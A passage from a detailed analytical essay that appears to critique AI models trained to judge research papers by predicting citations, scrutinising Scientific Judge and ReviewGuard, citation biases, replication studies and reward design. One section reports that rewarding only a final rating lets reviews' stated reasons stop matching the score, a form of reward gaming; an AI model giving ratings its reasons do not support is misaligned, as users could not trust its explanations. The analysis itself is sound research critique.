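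Results in biology were also mixed. Tong and colleagues tested the models on 160 pairs of papers from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, whose citation counts differed by at least 24 citations and 75%. The 30-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge improved from 45.0% to 71.2%, but the four-billion-parameter version improved only from 56.9% to 57.5%. Tong and colleagues say the training data contained no biology, although its small group of other fields includes arXiv's quantitative biology section.

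The two highest scores in the table are for measures the model never trained on. A model is unlikely to predict reviewers' ratings better than the citations it trained on, so these scores are probably high because the pairs were easier. The way Tong and colleagues chose the pairs for the ICLR test shows that those pairs were easier.

They began with submissions from 2017 to 2026. For each year, they removed the half whose reviewers were least confident and the half whose reviewers disagreed most. They kept only the top and bottom tenth of the remaining papers by average rating, with at most 75 papers from each end. Pairing papers from the upper half of this group with papers from the lower half gave 611 pairs, with a median rating difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, a theoretical analysis of graph neural networks has the highest possible rating and a method for building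 a list of emotive words in Amharic has the lowest. Before any training on citations, Qwen3-30B scored 76.8% on this test in the earlier version.

DeepReviewer's pairwise accuracy of 64% at ICLR 2025 comes from ordinary submissions, most of which have similar ratings. Suppose that the ratings of a reviewer model have a correlation r with those of human reviewers, that both follow bell curves, and that two papers are d standard deviations apart in the human ratings. The model then ranks the two papers correctly with probability

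Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With r = 0.4, about DeepReviewer's level, the model would be right for 63% of randomly chosen pairs. Papers from the top and bottom tenths are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, and for those the same model would be right 86% of the time. Selecting extreme pairs could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between 64% and 88.5%.

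Other differences between the two tests make the comparison even harder. Scientific Judge compares two papers and must pick the right one in both orders, while DeepReviewer rates one paper at a time. DeepReviewer reads the whole paper, but Scientific Judge reads only the abstract. For this test, Tong and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask which paper ICLR was more likely to accept, so part of the score may come from information about the conference already in the base model. Ordinary accept/reject decisions are much harder to predict. In *PaperScorer*, an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, predicted 63.0% of them correctly, and 70.6% when it also received an acceptance probability from a model trained on past decisions.

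The ICLR result shows that citations and reviewers' ratings partly agree at the extremes. A model trained to recognise papers that attract citations can usually tell a submission that reviewers rated very highly from one they rated very poorly. These pairs don't show whether it could also rank the large majority of submissions in between.

### Names, topics and reputations

Much of Scientific Judge's written reasoning concerns visibility. It predicted many citations for Jukebox, a music generator, partly because OpenAI had made it, and for a training algorithm because the abstract mentions the Qwen3 models. The model doesn't receive authors' names or affiliations, but titles and abstracts often reveal them. If reputation explained most of the model's success, it would be misleading to say it had learned taste.

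Tong and colleagues address this with additional test sets that control for author, institution and topic. If two papers have the same author, the model can't choose between them by recognising a famous name, and if they are on the same topic, it can't choose by favouring a fashionable one. Such controls can't remove every advantage. One laboratory may publish both the report on its flagship model and a minor side project, and the flagship's name in the abstract would still identify the paper likely to be cited more.

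The written explanations alone don't show whether the model has found a real reason why a paper will matter. Training rewards only the final letter, and a plausible argument is easy to write for either paper. On the YOLOv11 pair, the 30-billion-parameter model chose the wrong paper in both orders and argued that overviews typically get fewer citations than new benchmarks. The smaller model argued the opposite just as fluently when it gave its one correct answer.

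### What the experiment leaves open

Scientific Judge combines citation labels with RL, but its success doesn't show that RL was necessary. Neither the main paper nor its appendix includes a model trained on the same pairs by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This would be a simple comparison, since SFT could train the model to output the correct letter directly. Tong and colleagues compare Scientific Judge with its base model and with other models not trained on these labels, so their results show the benefit of training on the labels.

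Models can learn this kind of task through SFT. *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of papers and other research products that differed in citations, awards, patent references, media attention, GitHub stars or downloads. The model answers in one sentence, without written reasoning. On average, it predicted the winners better than OpenAI's o4-mini and models with up to 30 billion parameters that lacked this training. Its accuracy isn't comparable with Scientific Judge's because the pairs are different and the model sees each pair in only one order, so guessing scores 50%.

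Tong and colleagues acknowledge that scientific taste may include not only judging and proposing high-impact ideas but also other abilities, such as assessing whether an experiment is feasible or recognising distinctive research. Citation counts don't directly measure either of these. The team also notes that some important papers receive few citations at first, and suggests modelling how citations develop over time. This would help with older papers, but a 2024 paper's later citations don't exist yet.

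They also consider their division into fields too coarse and expect finer groups to give better pairs. Finer matching would probably lower the scores, because the model could no longer choose correctly just by recognising the more popular topic, but the remaining accuracy would be stronger evidence that the model is judging the research itself.

Finally, the model learned mainly from titles and abstracts. Tong and colleagues suggest adding more of each paper, such as its related-work section. That might help the model place a paper in its field, but it wouldn't help show whether the paper's claims are true, which depends on the proofs, data and experiments. A paper with a fatal error in its main proof can have the same abstract as a correct one.

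## What do citations measure, and what do they miss?

Training on citations assumes that a judgement is good if it predicts which work other researchers go on to use. There are several good reasons to assume this. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, counted 20,252 papers citing the 80 they studied, or about 250 each, whereas a conference submission gets three to five reviewers. Researchers who cite a paper also have a stake in judging it well, since building on a method that doesn't work wastes their time. They have years of hindsight. They also show what they find useful by using it, whereas reviewers fill in a form that asks for weaknesses.

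### How an early lead grows

Researchers find papers partly through other papers' reference lists, so each citation makes further ones more likely. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model in which a paper's chance of gaining the next citation rises with the number it already has.

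The opinions of 250 citing authors are therefore not independent, which limits the benefit of having so many. If the errors of any two citers have a correlation of ρ, then n citers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 250 citers are worth fewer than ten, and no number of additional citers would raise that above ten.

Take two equally good papers, A and B. A well-known researcher recommends A online, and A gets eight citations in its first year, while B gets four. Suppose that in every later year a paper gains two citations from people who find it independently, plus half its total so far from people who find it through earlier citations.

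| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 8 | 14 | 23 | 57 |
| Paper B | 4 | 8 | 14 | 37 |
| Gap | 4 | 6 | 9 | 20 |

Tong and colleagues require the papers in a training pair to differ by at least eight citations and 30%. Papers A and B fall short of these thresholds for two years and meet them in the third, and the gap never drops below 33% after that. The rule then accepts a lead that came from luck, because with time it has come to look like a real difference.

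How much harm this does depends on why A got its early lead. If A led only because it appeared in a quiet week, nothing in its abstract shows that, so the model can't learn to predict it. Over thousands of pairs, such accidents largely cancel out, as reviewers' moods do. But if A led because its abstract names a famous laboratory's system, the model can learn to favour famous laboratories, and will do so more reliably with more data.

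### Venues, reputations and kinds of paper

Two journals occasionally publish the same paper, which allows an unusually clean test of how a journal's prestige affects citations. Larivière and Gingras compared such duplicates in *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2010). The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor (a measure of how many citations a journal's articles usually get) received about twice as many citations as the other copy.

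*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) lists other influences on citations that earlier studies had found. Citations vary with the length of the title, whether it contains a colon, the size of the authors' social networks and the use of social media. They also tend to be higher for fashionable topics and for researchers whose earlier work already has many citations. Some of these influences are harmless to a model that judges abstracts, since it isn't given information such as the authors' networks. But it is given the title and the topic, so those could bias its judgments.

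Citation counts also depend on the kind of paper. Review articles attract more citations than original research, according to the psychology blog Replication Index, which notes that the psychologist Ed Diener's second and third most cited articles are both reviews. Measurement scales are also cited heavily, because researchers often keep using the first questionnaire developed for a concept, such as Rosenberg's 1965 self-esteem scale, instead of improving it, and they cite it each time. Datasets and software libraries probably benefit in the same way. A model can learn that review articles and tools get more citations than narrow theoretical results without learning to tell a good review article from a bad one.

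Citation labels can also miss a paper's importance when most of its citations come after the counting period. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement drew little attention for decades, then became heavily cited as quantum information grew into a field. Such cases are rare. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations within three years, and that very few articles become widely cited after the usual counting period. Late recognition therefore has little effect on a judge's average accuracy. It matters more to someone who wants the judge to find neglected work, because a model trained on these labels learns to neglect that work too.

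### Do experts and citations agree?

Dougherty and Horne write that, on balance, studies comparing citations with expert ratings of quality have found weak or inconsistent relationships. This is partly because the expert ratings are themselves unreliable: even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only about 0.58 with a typical reviewer's score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, took biomedical articles that at least three experts had recommended after publication on the platform H1 Connect and mixed them with unrecommended articles from the same journal issues. Matching by issue removes the advantage of appearing in a prestigious journal, which matching by subject doesn't do.

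Given titles and abstracts, language models could tell the two groups apart with more than 80% accuracy. They did much worse at telling whether an expert had called an article good, very good or excellent. Their accuracy on that task was below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models' judgments correlated positively but moderately with citation indicators.

Expert verdicts and citations seem to reflect somewhat different qualities. When the models were first given six similar articles with the experts' verdicts, they sometimes agreed better with the experts, but their agreement with citations didn't consistently improve. The two measures overlap enough that training a model on either should teach it something about the other, but the choice of label still matters.

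### Do researchers cite work that holds up?

The argument from real stakes implies that researchers cite sound results more than unsound ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this with 80 papers from psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Three large projects had repeated the papers' experiments, and half of the papers failed to replicate, meaning the new experiment found no statistically significant effect in the original direction.

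By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap didn't close once the failures were public, and only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined acknowledged the failure. Specialists had bet on the outcomes before the replications, and the papers they bet against also had more citations, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that citations express expert judgement.

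Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers relax their standards for interesting findings, but they couldn't test this. A reader commenting on a 2024 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman gives a simpler explanation. A surprising result is more likely to be a fluke and also more likely to attract attention, so the pattern could arise even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

Gelman's own complaints are about how people have read the study. The press release said that papers that fail to replicate get "153 times more" citations, when the actual difference is 153 citations. He also agrees with a reader, Carol Ting, that it is a mistake to label a paper replicable or not based on whether one new experiment passed a threshold. Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions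 to its own replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The result also depends on adjusting for differences between the projects. Without it, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report, papers with weaker replications had slightly fewer citations in the pooled data, not more. The adjustment is reasonable, since papers in *Nature* and *Science* receive far more citations than those in psychology journals and also replicated more often (62% versus 39%). Still, the finding comes from only 80 papers and changes direction with the analysis, so it needs support from larger samples.

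Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replications in psychology, 80 of them successful, and found that citations didn't predict success, though the estimate leaned slightly towards better replication for highly cited papers. They also checked the arithmetic in 45,144 articles. Articles with at least one error that changed whether a result was statistically significant averaged 52.1 citations, against 46.8 for the rest. But citations no longer predicted errors once the analysis allowed for factors such as research area, year and the number of tests.

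Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, likewise found no relationship between a paper's citations and its replicability. They used a machine-learning model to estimate replicability for more than 14,000 papers, so their result depends on the model's accuracy. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that the model's training data contained duplicated papers and that its predictions vary with writing style.

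Researchers gradually cite a paper less after it fails to replicate. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) compared citations to 228 papers before and after failed replications. Citations fell by an average of 14%, from about 24 to 21 a year, and the decline grew over time. Other criticism of the same papers may have contributed. A 14% drop is too small to change most labels based on citations, especially since citations from before the failure still count.

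In systems biology, by contrast, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that from 2013 to 2020, models whose results others could reproduce received about 3.4 more citations on average, an advantage of roughly 30%. The difference from psychology makes sense because someone who wants to extend a published computer model has to get it running first, while someone who mentions a psychological finding in an introduction loses nothing if it is false. The argument from real stakes therefore holds best where researchers cite work they have used.

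This evidence shows that citations in psychology carry little information about whether a result will hold up, though it doesn't show that citations favour false results in general. Citations may still be useful despite failing this one test, because soundness has several parts that are only weakly related. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, the correlations between three measures of repeatability (getting the same result from new data, from the same data and from other analyses) were only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Scientific Judge also learned mostly from physics, which none of these studies examined.

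### Can matching remove the distortions?

Tong and colleagues match papers by subcategory and date, which removes most of the advantage of older papers and of fields that cite a lot. But two machine-learning papers from the same month can still differ in venue, authors, topic and type of paper. Matching may even make the model rely more on these differences, because it removes the easier clues of age and field.

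Finer matching would remove more of the influence of prestige, but it would also remove useful information, because what looks like prestige partly reflects reviewers' decisions, some of which were right. If both papers in a pair had to come from the same venue, the model would never learn from the difference between a paper that a leading conference accepted and one that it rejected for good reasons.

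### The objection that citations come after the decision

Gong and colleagues think citations are the wrong kind of label. An evaluator has to decide whether an idea deserves attention before anyone can cite it. Citations accumulate over the following years and are influenced by the venue's prestige and the authors' networks. Predicting them is therefore a different task from the one reviewers and editors face. Gong and colleagues prefer to train on the standing of the journal that accepted the work, because it records the decision reviewers and editors made.

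Reviewers make a forecast when they judge a paper's significance, as doctors do when they give a prognosis. The right way to check a forecast is to wait and see what happens, so the delay in citations is not a flaw in itself. A later outcome is a fair test as long as it depends on what the evaluator was trying to predict.

The venue's influence on citations is the stronger part of the objection because it makes the label partly circular. Suppose an editor accepts a mediocre paper and the journal's prestige doubles its citations. The citation count then makes the editor's decision look correct. Labels based on journal standing have a similar weakness, because the editor's mistake directly determines the label. Journal standing is also not fully independent of citations, because Gong and colleagues checked the experts' ranking of journals against citation metrics and lists of recognised journals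 for seven of their eight fields.

Tong and colleagues' results give some evidence that Scientific Judge has learned more than prestige. The model also predicts which ICLR submissions reviewers rated higher, and reviewers gave those ratings before the conference could lend any paper its prestige. But high ratings get papers accepted and acceptance brings citations, so citation labels partly reflect reviewers' ratings. A model could therefore learn to predict those ratings because of the venue effect that Gong and colleagues complain about. The extreme pairs in this test weaken the evidence further.

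The tests that control for authors and topics are more persuasive. One has 541 pairs of computer-science papers in which both papers are linked to the same professor, appeared in the same quarter and belong to the same arXiv subcategories. The other has 245 pairs that a separate language model judged to be close in topic. Training on citations raised both Qwen3 models' scores on both tests by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

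These controls still leave several ways to win without judging quality:

- Sharing one professor doesn't mean sharing all the authors. One paper may come from a small student project and the other from a collaboration with a large company.
- Neither test matches the venue or the kind of paper, so a survey can still face a narrow technical result.
- The topic pairs may have entirely different authors, and the author pairs may have quite different topics within a subcategory.

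The author test also covers papers from 2015 to 2024, the period that supplied much of the training data. Tong and colleagues left out papers that were in their main test pool but describe no similar check against the training pairs, so the model may have seen some of the author test's papers with their labels. The topic test avoids this problem because its papers come from a pool kept out of training. On both tests, as on the main test, some of the gain may come from the model answering more consistently when the order of the papers changes.

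Together, the controls make it unlikely that Scientific Judge relies only on famous names or popular topics. It may also have learned to recognize original or important ideas, but it could equally have learned to prefer broad papers that many people have some reason to cite. A sharper test would compare pairs of original research papers by the same authors, on the same topic and from the same venue, and check whether the model prefers the one that independent experts rate higher.

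### Other signals from the community

Citations are only one sign of what researchers value, and others appear much sooner. Altmetric scores, for example, count mentions in the news, social media, blogs, policy documents and patents. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure attention rather than quality. A model trained on them would learn what makes a paper newsworthy. Newsworthiness could be a bad guide to truth, since Wu, Yang and Uzzi used a model to estimate that psychology papers with more media coverage were more likely to fail replication.

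Download counts include readers who don't publish, such as students, doctors and engineers, whom citations leave out almost entirely. But people usually download a paper before they know whether it is good, so the count mainly shows how many found the title and abstract interesting. A model trained to predict downloads would favour appealing descriptions over sound work.

Votes on websites that list new papers at least record an opinion, and they arrive within days. But voting takes little effort, a voter may have read only the abstract, and only people who use the site vote. If the site puts popular papers at the top, an early lead can grow in hours, rather than over years as it does with citations.

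Reuse of code comes closest to the ideal of a judgement with something at stake, because a program that depends on someone else's library stops working if the library does. A star on GitHub, where many researchers share their software, takes one click and works much like a vote. Measuring code reuse would reward methods that run reliably on other people's computers, and reuse is hard to earn with a striking claim alone. It would also reward good documentation and years of maintenance, which are valuable but are little evidence of the quality of the original idea, and it would give a theorem no credit at all.

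Combining several signals, as Ding and colleagues did in their test, can reduce the errors in each, but only those that the signals don't share. For example, a famous laboratory's announcement brings a paper more readers, stars, news coverage and eventually citations, so the combined score would still favour that paper.

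## What changes when a model trained on reviews is then rewarded for predicting citations?

For ReviewGuard, Rasool and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2-7B on peer reviews, then used RL to bring its ratings into closer agreement with the papers' later citations. The first stage is meant to teach the model how to criticise a paper, and the second to correct the reviewers' verdicts with hindsight. Rasool and colleagues were mainly interested in papers that a conference rejected but researchers later cited heavily.

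### Two stages for one model

The dataset contains 20,861 papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS, with their reviews and citation counts from December 2025. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate these reviews, including their ratings.

The second stage uses the 5,567 accepted papers. The model writes four reviews of each paper, each ending in a rating from 1 to 10, and GRPO compares the four. Only the rating affects the reward. Rasool and colleagues kept the 10,253 rejected papers for testing. They found that 2,365 of these had later appeared elsewhere, and used the 1,000 most cited of those for the main test.

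### How the citation reward works

For a paper with c citations and a review that gives it the rating r, the reward is

R = 10 − 1.8 · |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7

and training limits the result to between 1 and 14. The term c/5 turns citations into a target rating, so 30 citations call for a 6, and 50 or more call for a 10. Each point of error costs 1.8.

| Rating | Reward if the paper has 30 citations | Reward if it has 200 citations |
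|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 14.0 |

For the heavily cited paper, going from 6 to 7 adds 5.8 points, while each of the other steps from 5 upward adds 1.8. This can make a 7 the better choice even when a paper probably won't be heavily cited. Suppose the model can't tell whether a paper will get 30 citations or 200. Without the bonus, a 7 has a higher expected reward than a 6 only if the chance of 200 citations is above 50%, but with the bonus, a 24% chance is enough.

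The reward uses raw citation counts, without adjusting for a paper's subfield or age. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge the lack of adjustment for subfield. Tong and colleagues' matched pairs mostly avoid these problems.

### The reported results

| Main test, rejected papers | Reviewers | After SFT | After the citation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ratings with citations | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
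| Highly cited papers rated 7 or higher | 1.8% | 4.7% | 10.2% |

The best example is MMBench, a set of test questions for models that process both images and text. Reviewers at ICLR 2024 gave it an average score of 5.25, and the conference rejected it. The model fine-tuned on reviews gave it 5.0, and training to predict citations raised that score to 7.7. The paper later appeared at another conference and received 1,618 citations.

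Rasool and colleagues also tried other rewards, measuring the results on a separate validation set. Without the citation stage, the correlation was 0.279 and the model gave 4.9% of highly cited papers a 7 or higher. A simple reward for telling high from low citation counts raised these figures to 0.318 and 5.9%, and the full reward raised them to 0.461 and 10.2%. They conclude that the citation reward is the main source of the improvement.

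In the main test, however, two thirds of the improvement over the reviewers' correlation came from the first stage, before the model had trained on any citation counts. Averaging out individual reviewers' errors could explain some of that. But in two earlier studies, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with citations among rejected papers, so a correlation of 0.681 from a model that copies such scores needs further explanation.

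### Higher ratings and a fixed threshold

The share of papers rated 7 or higher is a poor measure of judgement, because a model can increase it by rating every paper higher. Ratings rose by 0.97 points on average. If reviewers' ratings of the highly cited papers follow a bell curve with 1.8% at 7 or above, adding 0.97 to every rating would raise that share to about 10% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, or about 13% with a standard deviation of 1 point. A uniform rise in ratings could therefore explain the whole increase to 10.2%.

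The comparison with reviewers is also unfair because every paper in this test was rejected. Conferences usually accept papers whose ratings average 7, so the reviewers' share had to be close to zero.

The numbers of papers are also small. Rasool and colleagues define the highly cited group as the top 12% in one place and the top quarter in another. If it is the top 12% of the 1,000 test papers, then 10.2% is about 12 papers out of 120, and ReviewGuard missed the other 108. They list ten papers as examples of successful rescues, but ReviewGuard gave only three of them a 7 or higher.

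A better test compares equal numbers of papers chosen by the model and by the reviewers. ReviewGuard's top 40% received about 13.6 percentage points more of the total citations than the reviewers' top 40%. A model can't improve this result by accepting more papers, so it is stronger evidence that the ranking improved.

### Ratings that don't follow the reward

ReviewGuard's ratings of accepted papers are hard to reconcile with the reward. Rasool and colleagues divided the 1,000 most cited accepted papers into ten groups of 100. The third column below shows the result of applying the reward's formula to each group's average citation count.

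| Group of accepted papers | Average citations | Rating with the highest reward | Reviewers | After SFT | After the citation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited | 405.8 | 10 | 6.68 | 6.81 | 7.22 |
| Fifth | 30.8 | 6.2 | 6.30 | 6.35 | 6.68 |
| Tenth | 11.6 | 2.3 | 6.51 | 6.39 | 6.52 |

In the tenth group, ratings of about 2 earn the highest reward, yet the citation stage raised ratings from 6.39 to 6.52. The other 4,567 accepted papers have even fewer citations, at most 11 each. So a rating of about 2 or lower earned the highest reward for at least 82% of the papers in the citation stage, and most of the training should have pushed ratings down.

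The penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model may have kept the ratings from falling far, but it can't explain why they rose. Either the training differed from the description or something other than the stated reward caused the rise. Until Rasool and colleagues explain this, the experiment is weak evidence about how rewarding citation prediction changes a model.

### Correlations that disagree

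The paper reports several correlations with citations for the same model, and they are far apart.

| Papers tested | Reviewers | After SFT | After the citation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most cited rejected papers | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
| All 2,365 rejected papers published later | not given | not given | 0.612 |
| 1,000 most cited accepted papers, in the comparison with other models | not given | 0.712 | 0.776 |
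| 1,000 most cited accepted papers, in the appendix | 0.18 | 0.289 | 0.427 |

The last two rows describe the same test on the same kind of papers, so at least one must be wrong. The caption above the third row's table gives a different figure, 0.762, which fits the percentages in that table better than 0.776 does.

The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. Keeping only the most cited papers should lower the correlation, just as selecting papers by their review scores does. If ratings and citation ranks follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.612 among all 2,365 papers should drop to about 0.40 among the top 1,000. Instead it rises to 0.776. Rasool and colleagues attribute the lower figure for the full set to noise among rarely cited papers. Such noise could make the expected drop smaller, but it probably couldn't turn it into a rise. The appendix's 0.427 is the most believable figure,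 but even there the model had an advantage, because the 1,000 accepted papers come from the 5,567 whose citations supplied the reward.

Rasool and colleagues also don't make clear which papers they used in the first stage. They describe a split by year, with 70% of the papers (2018 to 2022) for training and 15% (2024 and 2025) for testing. But they say they fine-tuned the model on 20,861 reviews, which is exactly the number of papers in the whole dataset. If the test papers were included, their reviews would help the model reproduce the reviewers' opinions but wouldn't directly reveal the papers' citations.

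ReviewGuard's split, which has 70% of the papers coming from 2018 to 2022, seems impossible. Its largest source is DeepReview-HF, a collection of 14,665 papers. The dataset that Zhu and colleagues built for DeepReviewer has 14,664 papers, all from ICLR 2024 or 2025. If these are the same collection, as the names and sizes suggest, about 70% of ReviewGuard's papers come from those two conferences, and at most about 30% can come from 2018 to 2022.

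### Did the model already know the famous papers?

MMBench and other papers on the list of rescues were public before Qwen2 came out in 2024, so Qwen2's original training data may have included text about them. Older papers in Scientific Judge's test have the same problem. ReviewGuard's review of MMBench suggests that this happened, because it includes the claim that the benchmark "has quickly become a de-facto standard", which nobody could learn from the submission.

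A model can benefit in this way without having seen a citation count. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) measured how well language models remember papers and found that the papers they remember better tend to have more citations. This held even for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models were trained. The paper's explanation is that quality, well-known authors and a popular topic lead people to discuss a paper online, in text that models are then trained on, and later to cite it.

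This kind of memory could explain why fine-tuning on reviews alone raised the correlation so much. Fine-tuning would teach the model to turn a vague familiarity with a paper into a rating. An editor who used the model on new submissions would not get this benefit, because nobody would have discussed most of them yet.

Topic may explain much of the rest. All ten listed rescues are about large language models or models that combine language with images, topics that attracted enormous interest in these years. A rule that gave every paper on language models an extra point would have found many of the same papers. Testing ReviewGuard on pairs of papers with the same topic and date, all newer than Qwen2, would remove most of these advantages.

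### The comparison with other models

Rasool and colleagues report that ReviewGuard ranks papers by future citations far better than several existing systems. They say they gave every model the same prompt and had it rate the 1,000 most cited accepted papers. But most of the competitors' results already appear in Zhu and colleagues' table for ICLR 2024, where the figures measure agreement with the reviewers' ratings.

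| Model | Reported correlation with citations | DeepReview's correlation with reviewers' ratings | Reported pairwise accuracy for citations | DeepReview's pairwise accuracy for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.1564 | 0.553 | 0.5526 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.231 | 0.2310 | 0.584 | 0.5844 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.354 | 0.3356 | 0.616 | 0.6160 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.356 | 0.3559 | 0.624 | 0.6242 |

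Both papers give five measures for each of these four models, and 18 of the 20 figures agree after rounding. Two different tests on different sets of papers could not plausibly produce that many matches, so the figures most likely came from the earlier table. That table's results for Claude and DeepSeek-V3 come from two reviewing systems with their own prompts, which contradicts the description of a single shared prompt.

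DeepReviewer's mean squared error is one of the two figures that differ, at 1.31 in the original and 1.99 in the newer table. The original value would have given DeepReviewer the lowest error of any model listed.

These four rows therefore give no information about how well the older systems predict citations, and the claim that ReviewGuard beats them needs a new test.

The row for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with no special training on reviews or citations, does not match the earlier table. The row may be correct, and it is much less favorable to ReviewGuard. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.748, almost as high as ReviewGuard's, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the three measures that don't involve ranking. If the row is correct, the two training stages brought ReviewGuard, a small model, roughly level with a much larger one, as training on citations did for Scientific Judge.

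### Do the written reasons still support the rating?

ReviewGuard's second stage rewards a single number at the end of a review, so the model can increase its reward by changing that number and leaving the rest of the review alone. This also incurs the smallest penalty for drift, because the penalty averages the change over all the tokens in a review and multiplies the result by 0.1. If the model raises the probability of one rating from 0.1 to 0.8 in a 250-token review, the penalty for that review grows by less than 0.001.

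Rasool and colleagues print reviews of two papers, each reviewed before and after the citation stage, and both pairs of reviews fit this pattern. One paper, LLM-QAT, is about compressing language models to use less memory. Its second review repeats all seven objections from the first, several word for word. It also adds three more objections and a suggested experiment, but raises the rating from 6.4 to 6.6.

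For MMBench, the rating rose from 5.0 to 7.7 even though the list of objections and suggestions grew from seven items to nine. The praise changed more than the criticism. The first review called the bilingual design "a useful addition", and the second called the paper's method for reducing position bias "clever, practical, and impactful".

Some of the criticism also seems to have little to do with the paper being reviewed. The later reviews of MMBench and LLM-QAT complain, in nearly the same words, that the tests don't cover conversations with several turns or "cross-modal" abilities, which combine text with images or sound. This is a sensible criticism of MMBench, but LLM-QAT compresses models that only process text.

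The model could hardly have checked most of its objections. In the comparison with other systems, it received only a paper's title and abstract, which aren't enough to confirm that an experiment is missing. In the first stage, each example was limited to 2,048 tokens, including the review, while the papers in Zhu and colleagues' dataset average about 10,000 tokens.

The second stage limited each review to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, with the rating at the end. The printed review of MMBench has nearly 300 words, so that limit would have cut it off before the rating. The reviews that earned rewards in training must have been shorter than the printed ones.

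Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate the written reviews. The two examples they chose can't show how often the text doesn't match the rating. However, a controlled experiment on another task suggests that the problem is common.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two answers to a user's request. Human experts had already chosen between the answers and explained why, and a language model had split their explanations into separate reasons. The researchers rewarded one model only for choosing the same answer as the expert. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the expert's, so a correct choice with entirely different reasons received no reward.

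| | Before training | Reward for the choice only | Reward for choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' reasons that the model also gave | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing the two | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Both models learned to choose about equally well during training, but their explanations changed in opposite ways. The model rewarded only for its choices stopped checking details and relied on remarks such as that one answer was "more detailed". Rewarding the reasons also helped on new tests. On JudgeBench, which requires careful reasoning, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1%.

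Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. That model's choices began to contradict its explanations, so neither reward was enough by itself. The experiment used everyday requests and code rather than research papers. Also, agreement with a human's reasons doesn't prove that those reasons led the model to its choice. Still, the experiment used the same training method as ReviewGuard and compared rewards directly, which Rasool and colleagues did only for the ratings.

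The same remedy would be hard to apply to ReviewGuard, because nobody has written reasons that support the citation-based ratings. For example, MMBench's reviewers explained why they gave it a 5, so rewarding the model both for repeating their reasons and for rating the paper a 10 would train it to contradict itself.

Later papers are one possible source of better reasons. *EchoReview* (2026) turns passages that cite a paper into review-style training examples. A passage might explain that a method works well on small datasets, or that the citing paper had to fix one of the method's weaknesses. These reasons come from the same community as the citations, and a model can learn them by imitation. But they are written with hindsight, so the model may learn to state things that nobody could have known when the paper was submitted, as ReviewGuard did with MMBench. This approach also can't explain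 why a paper went uncited, because there are no citing passages to learn from.

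## Does the training method matter more than the source of the labels?

ReviewGuard switched from imitation to reinforcement learning (RL) and from reviews to citations at the same time, so its results can't show which change mattered. Three experiments from 2026 allow a better comparison of the training methods because each used both on the same kind of label. In all three, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat RL on the main test, by between 4 and 19 percentage points.

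### What the two methods aim for

Suppose that a judge has to answer A or B in one word, and that among pairs that look like this one, the label is A 70% of the time. Let q be that share, and let p be the probability that the model gives to A. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) sets out the two standard objectives side by side. SFT maximises the log-probability of the labels, and RL maximises the expected reward. With a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, they become

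SFT: q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

RL: qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The SFT expression is largest when p equals q. When q is above 0.5, the RL expression increases linearly with p, so it is largest when p is 1.

| Probability the model gives to A | Average SFT loss | Average RL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

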